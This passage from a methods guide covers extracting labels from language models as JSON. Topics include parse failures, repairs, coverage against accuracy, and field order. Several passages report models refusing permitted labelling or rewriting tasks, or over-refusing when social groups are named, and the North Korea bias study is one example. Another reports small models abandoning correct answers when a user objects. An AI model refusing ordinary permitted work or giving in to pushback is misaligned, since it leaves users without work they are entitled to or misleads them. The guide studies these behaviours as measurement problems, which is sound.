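Limiting the "reason" field to, say, 250 characters would bring the problem back, because the validator would reject the whole object, including a good label, when the reason was too long. Sonnet 4.6 often exceeded such limits by only a little. When Verma raised the limits and validated the same 178 outputs again, failures fell from 28 to 10. It is therefore better to check how long the reasons are before setting a limit, or to set none.

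### Truncation and endless repetition

Longer outputs fail in other ways. In *TEMPLAR*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models read batches of radiology reports and write a JSON template of the fields a radiologist should fill in. The templates could exceed 13,000 tokens. Of 409 outputs from models run on the researchers' own computers, 115 could not be parsed even after a program had removed code fences and reasoning. Of these, 78 were truncated, 17 contained an abandoned object followed by a new one, 17 had surplus closing brackets after a complete object, and 3 had small syntax errors such as a trailing comma.

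Hu and colleagues classified the failures by the structure of the text, because the parser's error messages were unreliable. For example, if a model restarts in the middle of a string, Python may report an invalid control character instead of the restart.

Many of the truncated outputs were long because the model had started repeating itself. One list of permitted values had 1,719 entries, only six of them distinct. Duplicates made up 80.7% of the listed values in outputs that needed repair, compared with 5.0% in those that parsed normally. Hu and colleagues suggest that repetition lengthened the output until it reached a limit, but note that this may not explain every case. If it explains most of them, a higher token limit would only allow more repetition.

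An answer with one label and a short reason is much less likely to reach the token limit, unless the model gets stuck in a loop or uses up its tokens on reasoning. Reasoning may have caused Verma's single unreadable output, in which Sonnet 5 used all of its 4,096 tokens and returned no text.

*Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) also reports repetition, in a comparison of JSON with XML and YAML. Seven small models extracted information from 105 clinical notes without a fixed schema. The "open" prompt was for anything medically relevant, and the "targeted" prompts were for only medications, symptoms or demographic details. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a standard parser could read, for four of the models.

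| Model | Parameters | JSON, open | JSON, targeted | XML, open | XML, targeted | YAML, open | YAML, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 73.8 | 94.4 | 41.1 | 81.6 | 29.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 95.3 | 97.2 | 39.3 | 94.4 | 29.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 59.8 | 97.8 | 54.2 | 96.9 | 23.4 | 92.2 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.7 | 98.4 | 44.9 | 97.8 |

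JSON had the highest share of readable outputs for every model with both kinds of prompt. On average, 90.3% of outputs were readable at 14 billion parameters and 80.9% at 3 to 4 billion, but the prompt mattered more than model size. Labelling resembles the targeted setting because it asks for one narrow thing, so the JSON figures for that setting, 94% to 100%, are more relevant. Common syntax errors included missing quotation marks around values such as the blood pressure 128/68. When a program could find no object in the output, the model had usually repeated itself endlessly. Neveditsin and colleagues did not check whether the extracted information was correct.

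### Failures without an error message

*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used eight models to judge code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Each model had to return a list of errors and an overall quality label in JSON. Most models had few parsing failures, but gpt-oss-20b had them on more than 20% of prompts.

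Some judges also returned valid JSON with empty fields. This was rare overall, but when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B did it in more than 60% of its Polish answers and more than 80% of its Dutch ones. The model had almost no parsing failures in most settings, so a researcher who counted only parsing failures would have missed the problem. Requiring a quality label from a fixed list (an enum) would have exposed it, because an empty value is not on the list.

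*Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* reports further silent failures among 26 models that sorted 228 data records, many of them from sensors, by subject and type. Although JSON mode was on throughout, Phi-3.5 produced no usable output for 190 records, while more than half of the models had no such failures. In 117 cases across all the models, a model gave both correct values but swapped their fields. In the forum template, this swap would put "toxic" in the "reason" field and "Sarcastic praise" in the "label" field. The output would parse without error, and only the enum would reveal the mistake.

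### When "INCORRECT" became "CORRECT"

The parser can also record the wrong label when the model's output is fine. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied how often small models give up a correct answer to a trivia question when a user objects. Another model judged each answer as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first run recorded 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones, and no incorrect or unclear ones. It also recorded that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters had answered every trivia question correctly before the user objected.

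The parser counted every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT, because it only checked whether the verdict contained the string "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT". The researchers knew the result was impossible because they had read some of the wrong answers themselves. They fixed the parser by testing for "INCORRECT" first and matching only whole words. Because they had saved the models' answers, they only had to repeat the judging, which took minutes, whereas generating the answers had taken hours.

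For the forum comments, the program has to compare the entire value of the "label" field with each permitted label, because a whole-word search for "toxic" would also match "not toxic".

Aamir and Bin Adil found a similar problem when they searched the text of the models' answers for the correct solution. "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, but the model has abandoned it. Replacing the search with a judge model changed 134 of 772 labels for one model and 170 of 792 for the other. The search had understated how often the models gave in by about 18 and 24 percentage points.

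Counting how often each label appears is a quick way to find errors like the first one. If a category that the researcher has seen in the data never appears, or nearly every record gets the same label, something is probably wrong, though the fault may lie with the model. In the 26-model study, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had no output failures, but it gave mostly the same answer whatever the record and was right for only 3 of the 228. Smaller errors can leave the distribution looking plausible, so it also helps to compare a sample of raw outputs with the labels in the dataset.

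### Repairs, from the safest to the riskiest

A repair is safe if it only corrects the formatting of the model's output, but risky if the program or another model has to determine the label.

Removing a code fence is the safest repair because it leaves the object inside unchanged. In Verma's data, it would have raised the share of valid first attempts from 75.7% to 85.8%. The program should still validate the object afterwards, because many fenced outputs had a second fault.

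The program then extracts the object from the surrounding text by finding an opening curly bracket and its matching closing bracket and ignoring everything else. This deals with introductory prose and surplus brackets. If an output contains two complete objects, the program also has to choose between them, for example when the model first writes "not toxic" and then changes it to "toxic". Kasner and colleagues kept the last valid object, which makes sense if the model was correcting itself. But the last object might also be an illustration of the format, so if the labels differ, it is safer to treat the output as a failure.

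Truncated outputs need a stricter rule. Hu and colleagues kept only structures that were already complete, never added a field or value, and checked the result against the schema. Under this rule, no label can be recovered from a forum answer that stops in the middle of the reason. Some repair programs also close any open strings and brackets, which can produce a wrong label if one category begins with the name of another. For example, if the categories are "toxic" and "toxic towards a group", an answer of "toxic towards a group" that was cut off after "toxic" would be labelled "toxic".

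The next step is to repair field names. Using a short list of known variants, such as "lable" and "Label", carries little risk. Katzy and colleagues had translated the field names in their prompts, and their parser used such a list to map them back to English. Automatic matching to the closest name, as in *HUGO-CS*, handles unexpected misspellings, but it can pick the wrong field. If a model omits "label" and adds "alternative_label", the program might record the model's second choice as its first.

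A repaired field can also contain a wrong answer. In one example from the 26-model study, Phi-3.5 misspelt a field name and gave the value "WeatherObserved", when the correct value was "GtfsService", a type of public transport data. Correcting the field name would have replaced a missing label with a wrong one.

The same matching is much riskier for labels. Ignoring capital letters or replacing an underscore with a space is harmless, but choosing the most similar permitted label can select the wrong one. Similarity is commonly measured by edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. "Mildly toxic" is seven edits from "toxic" but six from "not toxic", so the program would record "not toxic" and reverse the meaning of the output. A researcher who wants "mildly toxic" to count as "toxic" should write that rule down.

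A retry produces a new answer, so the label may change along with the format. In Verma's study, retries led to a valid output for 679 of the 704 first attempts that failed. Every retry included the error message, so it is unclear how much the message helped. Resending the same prompt is sometimes enough. Hu and colleagues sent one prompt twice to ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 at temperature zero, and got one complete output and one that was cut off. In a full run, only 6 of 22 batches succeeded at the first attempt, and getting outputs for the rest took 17 rounds of retries.

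The wording of the retry message may affect the label. In Aamir and Bin Adil's study, two small models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases when a user objected, sometimes only with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Those objections were about the content of the answer, and a complaint about formatting may well do less harm. Still, a message such as "Your answer was wrong" could lead the model to reconsider its label when only a bracket was missing. It is better to name the exact fault and ask the model to keep its label. If the first output contained a readable label, the program can check whether the retry changed it.

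If a model refuses to assess a comment, or writes "mildly toxic" because none of the categories fits, retrying will probably produce a permitted label eventually. That label may reflect the repeated requests more than the comment. Limiting retries to one or two and including an "unclear" option reduce this risk.

The riskiest repair is to have a second model convert the failed answer into JSON, which amounts to two-step labelling applied only to the failures. It can recover a clear verdict from prose that simple rules can't parse, as Aamir and Bin Adil's judge did with "it's not Mars, it's Venus". But if the first model's answer contains no verdict, the second model has to supply one. Given the truncated reason "The comment praises the user for reading a map, but", it might guess the ending and answer "toxic".

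The second model should therefore see only the first answer, without the forum comment. Otherwise it can label the comment itself, and the dataset will contain labels from two models. The second model also needs a value such as "no label given", separate from "unclear", for answers without a verdict. The researcher can ask it to quote the words that state the verdict, then have the program check that they appear in the first answer.

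A script that repairs JSON output should save the raw output and record which repair produced each label. The researcher can then undo a bad repair without running the model again, and check the repaired labels separately against the gold labels.

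## Coverage, and how accurate the added labels are

Templates, repairs and enforced schemas all add labels to items that would otherwise have none. The benefit to the dataset depends on how many of these labels are right, and a single accuracy figure may not show this.

### The arithmetic of added labels

For *N* items, of which *n* have a permitted label and *k* have the right one, coverage and the two kinds of accuracy defined earlier are

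$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy on parsed items} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy on all items} = \frac{k}{N}$$

Accuracy on all items is therefore coverage multiplied by accuracy on parsed items.

Suppose a researcher uses a model to label 1,000 forum comments twice, once in free-form prose and once with a JSON template. A program extracts whatever labels it can find from the output.

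| | Free-form answers | JSON template |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 850 | 1,000 |
| Correct labels | 765 | 860 |
| Coverage | 85% | 100% |
| Accuracy on parsed items | 90% | 86% |
| Accuracy on all items | 76.5% | 86% |

The template looks worse by accuracy on parsed items and much better by accuracy on all items. If the first 850 labels stayed the same, the template added 150 labels, of which 860 − 765 = 95 are right, or 63%. In general, with 1 for the run with fewer labels and 2 for the other,

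$$\text{accuracy of the added labels} = \frac{k_2 - k_1}{n_2 - n_1}$$

The dataset gains 95 correct labels and 55 wrong ones. That may be worthwhile if people will review every comment labelled toxic, but the 55 errors can badly distort an estimate of how common toxic comments are, especially if the model tends to write "not toxic" when it is unsure. The researcher knows which 150 comments had no label in the free-form run, and can easily mark them in a separate column and check their new labels against gold labels.

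The 63% figure depends on the first 850 labels staying the same, but the template may make the model less accurate on comments it could already label. If only 740 of those 850 labels are right with the template, and the total is still 860, then 120 of the 150 added labels are right, or 80%. Distinguishing these two cases requires comparing the labels comment by comment.

### Dropping, failing or filling in unlabelled items

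*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) left out items without a usable label when calculating accuracy. The researchers collected 362,928 annotations from three 2023 models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM2 and the small open model Falcon7b. The models labelled comments as toxic or not, film reviews by sentiment, tweets by their stance towards a rumour, and headlines about gun violence by how they framed the story. Each task had 8 or 16 versions of the prompt, which varied in length and in whether they included definitions, asked for an explanation, or asked for numerical scores instead of a label. The researchers did not enforce an output format. They used a program to search each answer for a permitted label, and called the share of usable answers "compliance".

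Compliance varied widely with the model and the prompt. ChatGPT's compliance averaged at least 98% on three of the four tasks, whatever the prompt. Falcon7b's averaged 72% on rumour stance when the prompt asked for a label, but only 17% when it asked for scores. PaLM2 often answered "negative" to a sentiment question whose options included "very negative" and "somewhat negative". An enum would have prevented this. PaLM2 also often refused to answer on the gun violence headlines.

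Dropping these failures can reverse a ranking of prompts. The table shows PaLM2's results. The last column is the product of the other two. It is approximate because the published figures are averages over several prompts.

| PaLM2's task and prompt | Compliance | Accuracy on parsed items | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, concise | 73.6% | 55.6% | 41% |
| Sentiment, standard length | 96.0% | 51.5% | 49% |
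| News frames, with definitions | 0.7% | 76.3% | 0.6% |
| News frames, without definitions | 40.4% | 62.1% | 25% |

A researcher who looked only at accuracy on parsed items would choose the concise sentiment prompt and end up with fewer correct labels. In the extreme case of the news frames, the apparent 14-percentage-point gain in accuracy from adding definitions is based on about ten of the 1,301 headlines per prompt, as Atreja and colleagues warn in a footnote.

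High compliance did not guarantee useful labels either. ChatGPT complied on more than 99% of the rumour tweets and was right on 62%. A program that always answered "comment", by far the most common stance, would have been right on 84%.

Other researchers count a missing label as a wrong one. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, 200 multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. Their parser accepted loosely formatted answers, so they marked an answer wrong if the parser found no option in it. Averaged over all prompts, the parser found no option in 42.7% of Llama 2's answers and 30.5% of Llama 3's.

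Under this rule, Llama 2 was right on only 18.5% of the questions, which is worse than guessing among four options. Dividing that figure by coverage gives its accuracy on readable answers, which was about 32%. The same division helps explain the results of training the models on ten sample questions from each of seven areas of law.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on parsed items |
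|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untrained | 57.3% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Llama 2, trained | 94.7% | 31.7% | 33% |
| Llama 3, untrained | 69.5% | 35.7% | 51% |
| Llama 3, trained | 98.4% | 51.6% | 52% |

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that training made the models better at answering the exam questions as well as at following the prompt. At this stage, though, nearly all the gain came from coverage. With the largest training set, Llama 2's accuracy on parsed items did rise to about 39%, while Llama 3's stayed at 52%.

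A researcher can also give missing labels a fixed value. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent the same risky requests to several models up to 100 times each and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each response was safe. An unreadable verdict became "unknown" and scored 0, the same as a harmful response. This is cautious for a safety estimate, because unreadable verdicts can make a model look more dangerous than it is, but never safer. The rule made no difference to the results, because the program, which tidied up the judge's JSON before reading it, obtained a label from all 72,620 verdicts.

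Filling in a substantive label requires a stronger assumption. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), a study of hate speech detection, recorded every content-policy refusal as "hateful", on the assumption that hate speech had triggered the filter. But a filter might also block a victim's account that quotes a slur. Where gold labels exist, a researcher can test the assumption by counting how many refused items are labelled hateful.

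Whichever rule a study follows, it helps to publish coverage beside accuracy. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports both for 16 small models that judged whether answers to test questions were correct. One of them, LLaMA-3.2-1B, was right 43.2% of the time when it had only 10 tokens for its verdict, and 65.5% when it had room to reason. The parser could read 94.0% of its verdicts in the first case and 97.4% in the second. Accuracy on parsed items was therefore about 46% and 67%, so unreadable verdicts explain very little of the difference.

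### How much a template adds

The bar-exam study also compared JSON with Markdown and numbered lists. None of the prompts enforced a format. Without a worked example in the prompt, both untrained models gave fewer unreadable answers in JSON than in the other two formats. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that JSON's fixed structure leaves a model fewer ways to continue. Adding an example also considerably reduced the number of unreadable answers.

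*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a larger gain, but under unusual conditions. In a pilot study, two models judged which of two answers to a prompt was better, ten times for each of 80 prompts, and ended each response with A, B or tie. The parser could not read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, but it could read nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's. After Ayyagari enforced a JSON schema, Gemini's failures fell to about zero.

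The missing verdicts came from responses that hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching the verdict. An explanation for this task usually takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the long responses to a generation bug that made the model repeat itself, and thinks the pilot's minimal reasoning budget triggered the bug. A normal budget would probably have prevented most of the failures without a schema. It is unclear why the schema worked so well, because a model can also repeat itself inside a JSON string. Ayyagari suspects that enforcing the schema also steered the model away from repetition.

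Schema compliance can improve without improving coverage of the label itself. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) had four open models turn 300 restaurant orders into JSON objects, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the schema enforced, keeping everything else the same. Each object had a status field, effectively a label, with three permitted values for accepting the order, asking for clarification or rejecting it as unsafe. The table gives percentages of orders, with the prompted result first and the enforced result second. To count as fully right, an order also needed exactly the right items, quantities, sizes and dietary constraints.

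| Model | Fits the schema | Right status | Fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 → 100 | 98.0 → 98.7 | 83.0 → 81.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 → 100 | 78.7 → 78.0 | 31.3 → 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 → 100 | 74.3 → 69.7 | 31.7 → 36.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7 → 100 | 60.0 → 61.0 | 0.0 → 2.0 |

With enforcement, 94 more of Llama's 300 objects fitted the schema, but only 13 more orders were fully right, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama also got the status right less often than it did without enforcement. Without enforcement, it got the status right in 74.3% of cases, although only 68.7% of its objects fitted the schema, so Li's program could evidently read the status in many objects that broke the schema elsewhere. A labelling script that needs only the "label" field may likewise gain less from enforcement than one would expect from the compliance figures.

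In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured schema compliance and correctness for 21 models. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to fill in the schema's fields. One question was whether two film directors had the same nationality, and its schema had fields for their names and nationalities, the answer and the reasoning. The models were given the schema only in the prompt, and any output that broke it scored zero.

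On 5,000 texts, most models almost always followed the schema, but even the best got only 83.0% of the values right. The 16 models with over 97% compliance got between 17% and 25% of the values wrong, according to the results table in Singh and colleagues' paper. Singh and colleagues write that the range was 17% to 31%, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which complied only 85.8% of the time. Much of that model's poor result came from broken outputs. In outputs that fitted the schema, it got about 81% of the values right, close to GPT-5.4's 82.5%.

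These error rates don't apply directly to labelling. The benchmark requires an exact match, so "United States" counts as wrong if the expected value is "American". An enum would remove this kind of error.

A smaller experiment in the same paper enforced the schema on 115 meeting transcripts, where the models did much worse.

| Model | Fits the schema: prompted | Fits the schema: enforced | Values right: prompted | Values right: enforced |
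|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Surprisingly, GPT-5.4's outputs fitted the schema less often with enforcement, and the paper does not explain why. Enforcement changed accuracy on the outputs that fitted the schema by less than one percentage point for all three models. So the outputs it added for the two Gemini models were about as accurate as the others, although there were only about eleven per model.

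The bar-exam results look similar. If the answers that were already readable stayed the same, the formula for added labels gives an accuracy of about 35% for Llama 2 and 55% for Llama 3, slightly above their earlier accuracy on parsed items. These figures are rough because training probably changed some of the earlier answers. They are consistent with formatting causing most of the gaps, since a model can misformat an easy answer as well as a hard one. For PaLM2's sentiment labels, however, the added labels were less accurate than the earlier ones. By the same formula, about 38% of the labels added by moving from the concise prompt to the standard one were right, compared with 56% of the labels from the concise prompt.

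### Why the missing items are rarely a random sample

In most labelling projects, missing labels are not spread at random, so dropping the unlabelled items can bias the dataset as well as shrink it. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of observing an outcome depends on its value, which may itself be unknown (*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, 2026). For example, if a model refuses to assess the most abusive forum comments, the unlabelled comments will be toxic more often than the rest, and a researcher who drops them will underestimate toxicity.

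Several studies found refusals concentrated in this way:

- In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini's safety filter blocked only about 1.1% of inputs. Among the blocked items that the researchers could trace to a search topic, the rate was about 4.8% for nudity and near zero for gambling, dangerous challenges and drugs. Only 23 items were traceable, so these rates are uncertain.
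- In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), models predicted how people would feel about an image. GPT-4.1 blocked sexually explicit images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked images of severe violence. The researchers therefore compared all the models again on sets without the blocked images, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some of the most disturbing pictures.
- *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) covers a related task, rewriting hate speech in polite language. Refusal rates reached 32.5% on a dataset with many names of social groups, against a maximum of about 20% on two others. The paper suggests that models overestimate how harmful a text is when it mentions such groups.

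Long answers can cluster as well. Ayyagari dropped the unreadable verdicts and found no identifiable group of prompts behind them, but they were unevenly spread. Most comparisons kept at least nine of their ten verdicts, while one lost all ten. Because the overall failure rate was 24%, those that kept fewer than nine must have lost more than a third of their verdicts on average.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) compares results when refusals are dropped and when they are kept. Three small models answered questions about people with mental health conditions, such as whether they would rent the person a room. Half of the questions described the person as American and half as North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 refused, in 43 of 60 cases for North Koreans and 20 of 60 for Americans. In a second set of questions, about what action to take, it refused in 58 of 60 cases for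 North Koreans and 33 of 60 for Americans. Dropping the refusals removes this difference in treatment from the data.

Keeping the refusals did not solve the problem. Kashif and colleagues ran them through seven automatic measures of bias, including word lists and language models acting as judges. Most of the measures that could distinguish between answers rated a polite refusal as unbiased. Without refusals, Mistral, as a judge, had flagged answers about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 3.78, so North Koreans, the group Llama refused more often, appeared to face less bias than before. One word list showed a larger disparity, but only because it included "can", which the program found in "I can't". The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in completed answers.

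This requires an accurate count of refusals, which is difficult to get. The same researchers' program searched for phrases such as "I can't" and at first missed 20 refusals because Llama had written a curly apostrophe. If these had stayed uncounted, the ratio between the two groups on the second set of questions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. A judge model can also mistake answers for refusals. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people checked 500 responses that a judge model had classified as refusals and found a real answer in 27.2% of them. A screening method then flagged 36.5% of all the supposed refusals as probably not genuine. Many of those flagged came from models that gave long, hedged, off-topic answers.

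### What missing labels do to a prevalence estimate

Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 forum comments and marks 200 of them as toxic. Dropping the other 200 comments gives an estimate of 200 / 800, or 25%. If none of the missing comments is toxic, the true share is 200 / 1,000, or 20%. If all of them are, it is 400 / 1,000, or 40%. With *p* positive labels and *m* missing ones, the limits are

$$\frac{p}{N} \leq \text{prevalence} \leq \frac{p + m}{N}$$

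The distance between the limits is *m*/*N*, the share of items without a label. At 99% coverage it is one percentage point, and at 80% it is twenty. The TikTok audit had few missing items, so assigning all the blocked and unreadable ones to "harmful" or all to "not harmful" moved its main estimates by at most 1 to 3 percentage points and did not change the order of the three countries.

When the limits are too far apart to be useful, the researcher can label a random sample of the missing comments by hand. If 25 out of 50 are toxic, about 100 of the 200 missing comments probably are too, and the estimate for the whole forum becomes 30%. This takes much less work than labelling all 200, and the sample also shows whether the missing comments differ from the rest.

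The limits assume that the 800 existing labels are correct. Errors among them can matter more than the gaps, particularly for rare categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which one item in a thousand truly violates a policy. A model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless items would nearly double the estimate, because about half of the items it flags would be harmless. If *r* is the share of true cases that the model catches and *f* the share of other items that it wrongly flags, the measured share is

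$$\text{measured} = r \times \text{true} + f \times (1 - \text{true})$$

A researcher who knows *r* and *f* can solve this for the true share. Both have to come from gold labels on comparable items. If the model makes more mistakes on the added labels than on the others, *r* and *f* measured on the easier items will give the wrong correction.

### When a refusal or a doubt becomes a label

Full coverage leaves no missing labels, but it can hide where the model had trouble. Suppose a model would have answered in prose that it cannot judge a comment without the rest of the thread. Without enforcement, the researcher sees an empty cell. If an enforced schema permits only "toxic" and "not toxic", the researcher sees a label that looks like any other. The prevalence estimate, which was a range because of the missing labels, becomes a single number, although nobody knows any more about the comment.

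A model can also avoid a harmful label without refusing. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compared three open models on sensitive labelling tasks. Zephyr often gave offensive texts a harmless label, while Mistral and Qwen labelled 60.4% and 53.3% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech. The paper describes Zephyr as hesitant to assign labels that people find undesirable, but the cause is unclear because the three models differ in many ways. Coverage figures would not reveal these errors, since all the labels are permitted. To find them, a researcher has to compare the model's labels with gold labels and count the errors in each direction.

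An abstain option makes doubt visible again. In the example at the start of this section, the template produced 860 correct and 140 wrong labels. Suppose the researcher adds "unclear" to the enum, and the model chooses it for 100 comments on which it had been right only half the time:

| | Forced choice | With "unclear" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 860 | 810 |
| Wrong labels | 140 | 90 |
| Marked unclear | 0 | 100 |
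| Accuracy when the model chose a category | 86% | 90% |
| Accuracy on all items | 86% | 81% |

Coverage is 100% in both columns because "unclear" is a permitted label. Accuracy on all items falls with the abstain option, since every comment here has a gold label of "toxic" or "not toxic", which "unclear" never matches. A researcher who compared templates by this figure alone would reject the abstain option, even though it leaves 50 fewer comments wrongly labelled "toxic" or "not toxic" and identifies 100 comments for a person to label. If that person labels them all correctly, the dataset will have 910 correct labels.

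Abstentions and missing labels should be counted separately. In *Large Language Models for Integrating Social Determinant of Health Data* (2024), models had to sort data about social influences on health into five numbered categories, or answer with a question mark if they could not decide. The researchers counted question marks as refusals and any answer outside the permitted forms as a non-response. Many question marks may mean that the categories are vague, while many non-responses suggest that the model did not follow the prompt. A script that records both as an empty cell loses this information.

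Models also have to use the option when they should, and some rarely do. In Li's study, 120 of the 300 orders called for clarification or rejection. Qwen3-30B accepted a burger with pineapple, which was not on the menu, and Gemma-2-2B accepted satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Gemma chose the right status for about 60% of the orders, the same score it would have got by accepting everything. Some of the orders that models wrongly accepted could cause harm or could not be carried out. Enforcing the schema reduced these mistakes only from 18.4% to 16.1% of orders on average. GPT-OSS 120B, a stronger model, made none of them with the same three options when the schema was enforced.

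## How the design of the schema changes the label

Adding "unclear" to the enum changes some labels. Swapping two fields or writing the categories as numbers can also change labels, even though these edits look cosmetic.

### The reason before the label, or after it

A model writes from left to right, so a field can influence only the fields after it. Suppose that for the comment about the map, a model starts with a probability of 0.50 for "not toxic", 0.45 for "toxic" and 0.05 for "unclear".

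If the template puts the label first, the decoder has to choose from these probabilities. At temperature zero it picks "not toxic", and the model continues with a reason that suits this label:

```json
{"label": "not toxic", "reason": "Congratulates a user on reading the map."}
```

If the reason comes first, the model may mention the sarcasm before it reaches the label, and the probability of "toxic" could then rise to 0.90:

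```json
{"reason": "Sarcastic praise that mocks the other user.", "label": "toxic"}
```

With *c* for the prompt and comment, *r* for the reason and *l* for the label, the probability of the whole answer is

$$\text{label first: } P(l \mid c)\,P(r \mid c, l) \qquad\quad \text{reason first: } P(r \mid c)\,P(l \mid c, r)$$

When the template puts the label first, the label's probability does not depend on the reason. The reason may read like a careful justification, but the model wrote it after the label was fixed. If a model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, each pair of label and reason would have the same probability in either order, and the order would not matter. Language models are not that consistent, and writing the reason first gives them more text to work from when they choose the label.

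A reason written before the label can also lead the model to the wrong label. If the reason begins "Praise for a user", the model will almost certainly choose "not toxic". Asking for a reason can also shift labels in one direction. Atreja and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled 34% more content neutral when the prompt asked for an explanation.

Parsers and validators ignore the order of the fields, so a finished dataset doesn't show the order in which the model wrote them. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found it by inspecting the raw output. One of their tasks was to join the last letters of several words, which is much easier if the model first writes down each letter. The template had a "reason" field for this working, but in JSON mode GPT-3.5 Turbo put "answer" before "reason" in every response, so it had to answer without any working. Accuracy on this task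 was significantly lower in JSON mode than when the prompt simply asked for JSON. At least part of the apparent drop in accuracy from using JSON therefore came from answering before reasoning.

Labelling a forum comment takes fewer steps than joining letters, and the evidence for putting the reason first is thinner and less consistent. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) concludes that explanations make a model's judgements more accurate and closer to those of people. But *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that when the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 scored generated texts from 0 to 2, its scores agreed better with human annotations if it gave the score before the explanation. This order also reduced the tokens needed per judgement from about 150 to 10, because the researchers needed only the score. Putting the reason first is still a sensible default.

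### The order that each provider enforces

JSON mode leaves the order of the fields to the model, while constrained decoding usually fixes it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the output follows the order of the keys in the schema. Users quote this documentation in the forum threads *Structured output JSON reorder in playground* and *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*. But a user in the first thread suspected that OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out prompts, sometimes reordered a schema when saving it.

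Anthropic also keeps the schema's field order, except that it puts required fields before optional ones. If a researcher made "reason" optional because some comments hardly need an explanation, Claude would write the required label first, even if "reason" were at the top of the schema.

Google's Gemini used to sort fields alphabetically by default, so "label" would have come before "reason". In the thread *Output order in structured outputs*, a user wanted the model to fill in "reasoning" before "primary_categories" and got the opposite. Renaming "reasoning" to "explanation" put it first. Gemini 2.5 and later models keep the schema's order, according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). Labels from older Gemini scripts may therefore have been generated in a different field order than the code suggests.

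A schema can also make the model choose a label before it writes the reason, even when the reason field appears first. In a content-moderation example, Google lets the model return one of two objects. The object for spam starts with a "reason" field, followed by the type of spam, and the object for other content starts with a "summary" field. As soon as the model writes the field name "reason", it has classified the content as spam. The text of the reason can still affect the type of spam, but not whether the content is classified as spam. Starting both objects with the same neutral field would avoid this.

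Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse a request if a field asks for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. A template with a field called "step_by_step_reasoning" could therefore reduce coverage on Claude but work normally with other models.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they begin the JSON object. The label can draw on that thinking even if "label" is the first field, so the order of the fields should matter less for these models. Direct tests of this on labelling tasks are hard to find, and the indirect evidence shows only that reasoning can change a label.

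In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, GPT-5 compared two business plans 120 times with low reasoning effort and 120 times with high effort. With high effort, the average score rose from 54.6 to 65.0 out of 100, and the scores were more spread out. There was no correct score for comparison, so the higher average may be better or worse.

It is also hard to be sure that a model is not reasoning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten frontier models for a single digit, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Five of them still produced more than 100 hidden tokens per answer on average, and Qwen3.7-Plus produced 512. A test of field order on such a model may find no difference because the model reasoned in both versions. Comparing the number of tokens billed with the length of the visible answer would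 reveal the hidden reasoning.

### Several criteria in one object

Researchers often want more than one judgement about each text. A template for the forum comments could ask separately about insults, threats and attacks on groups, then ask for an overall label:

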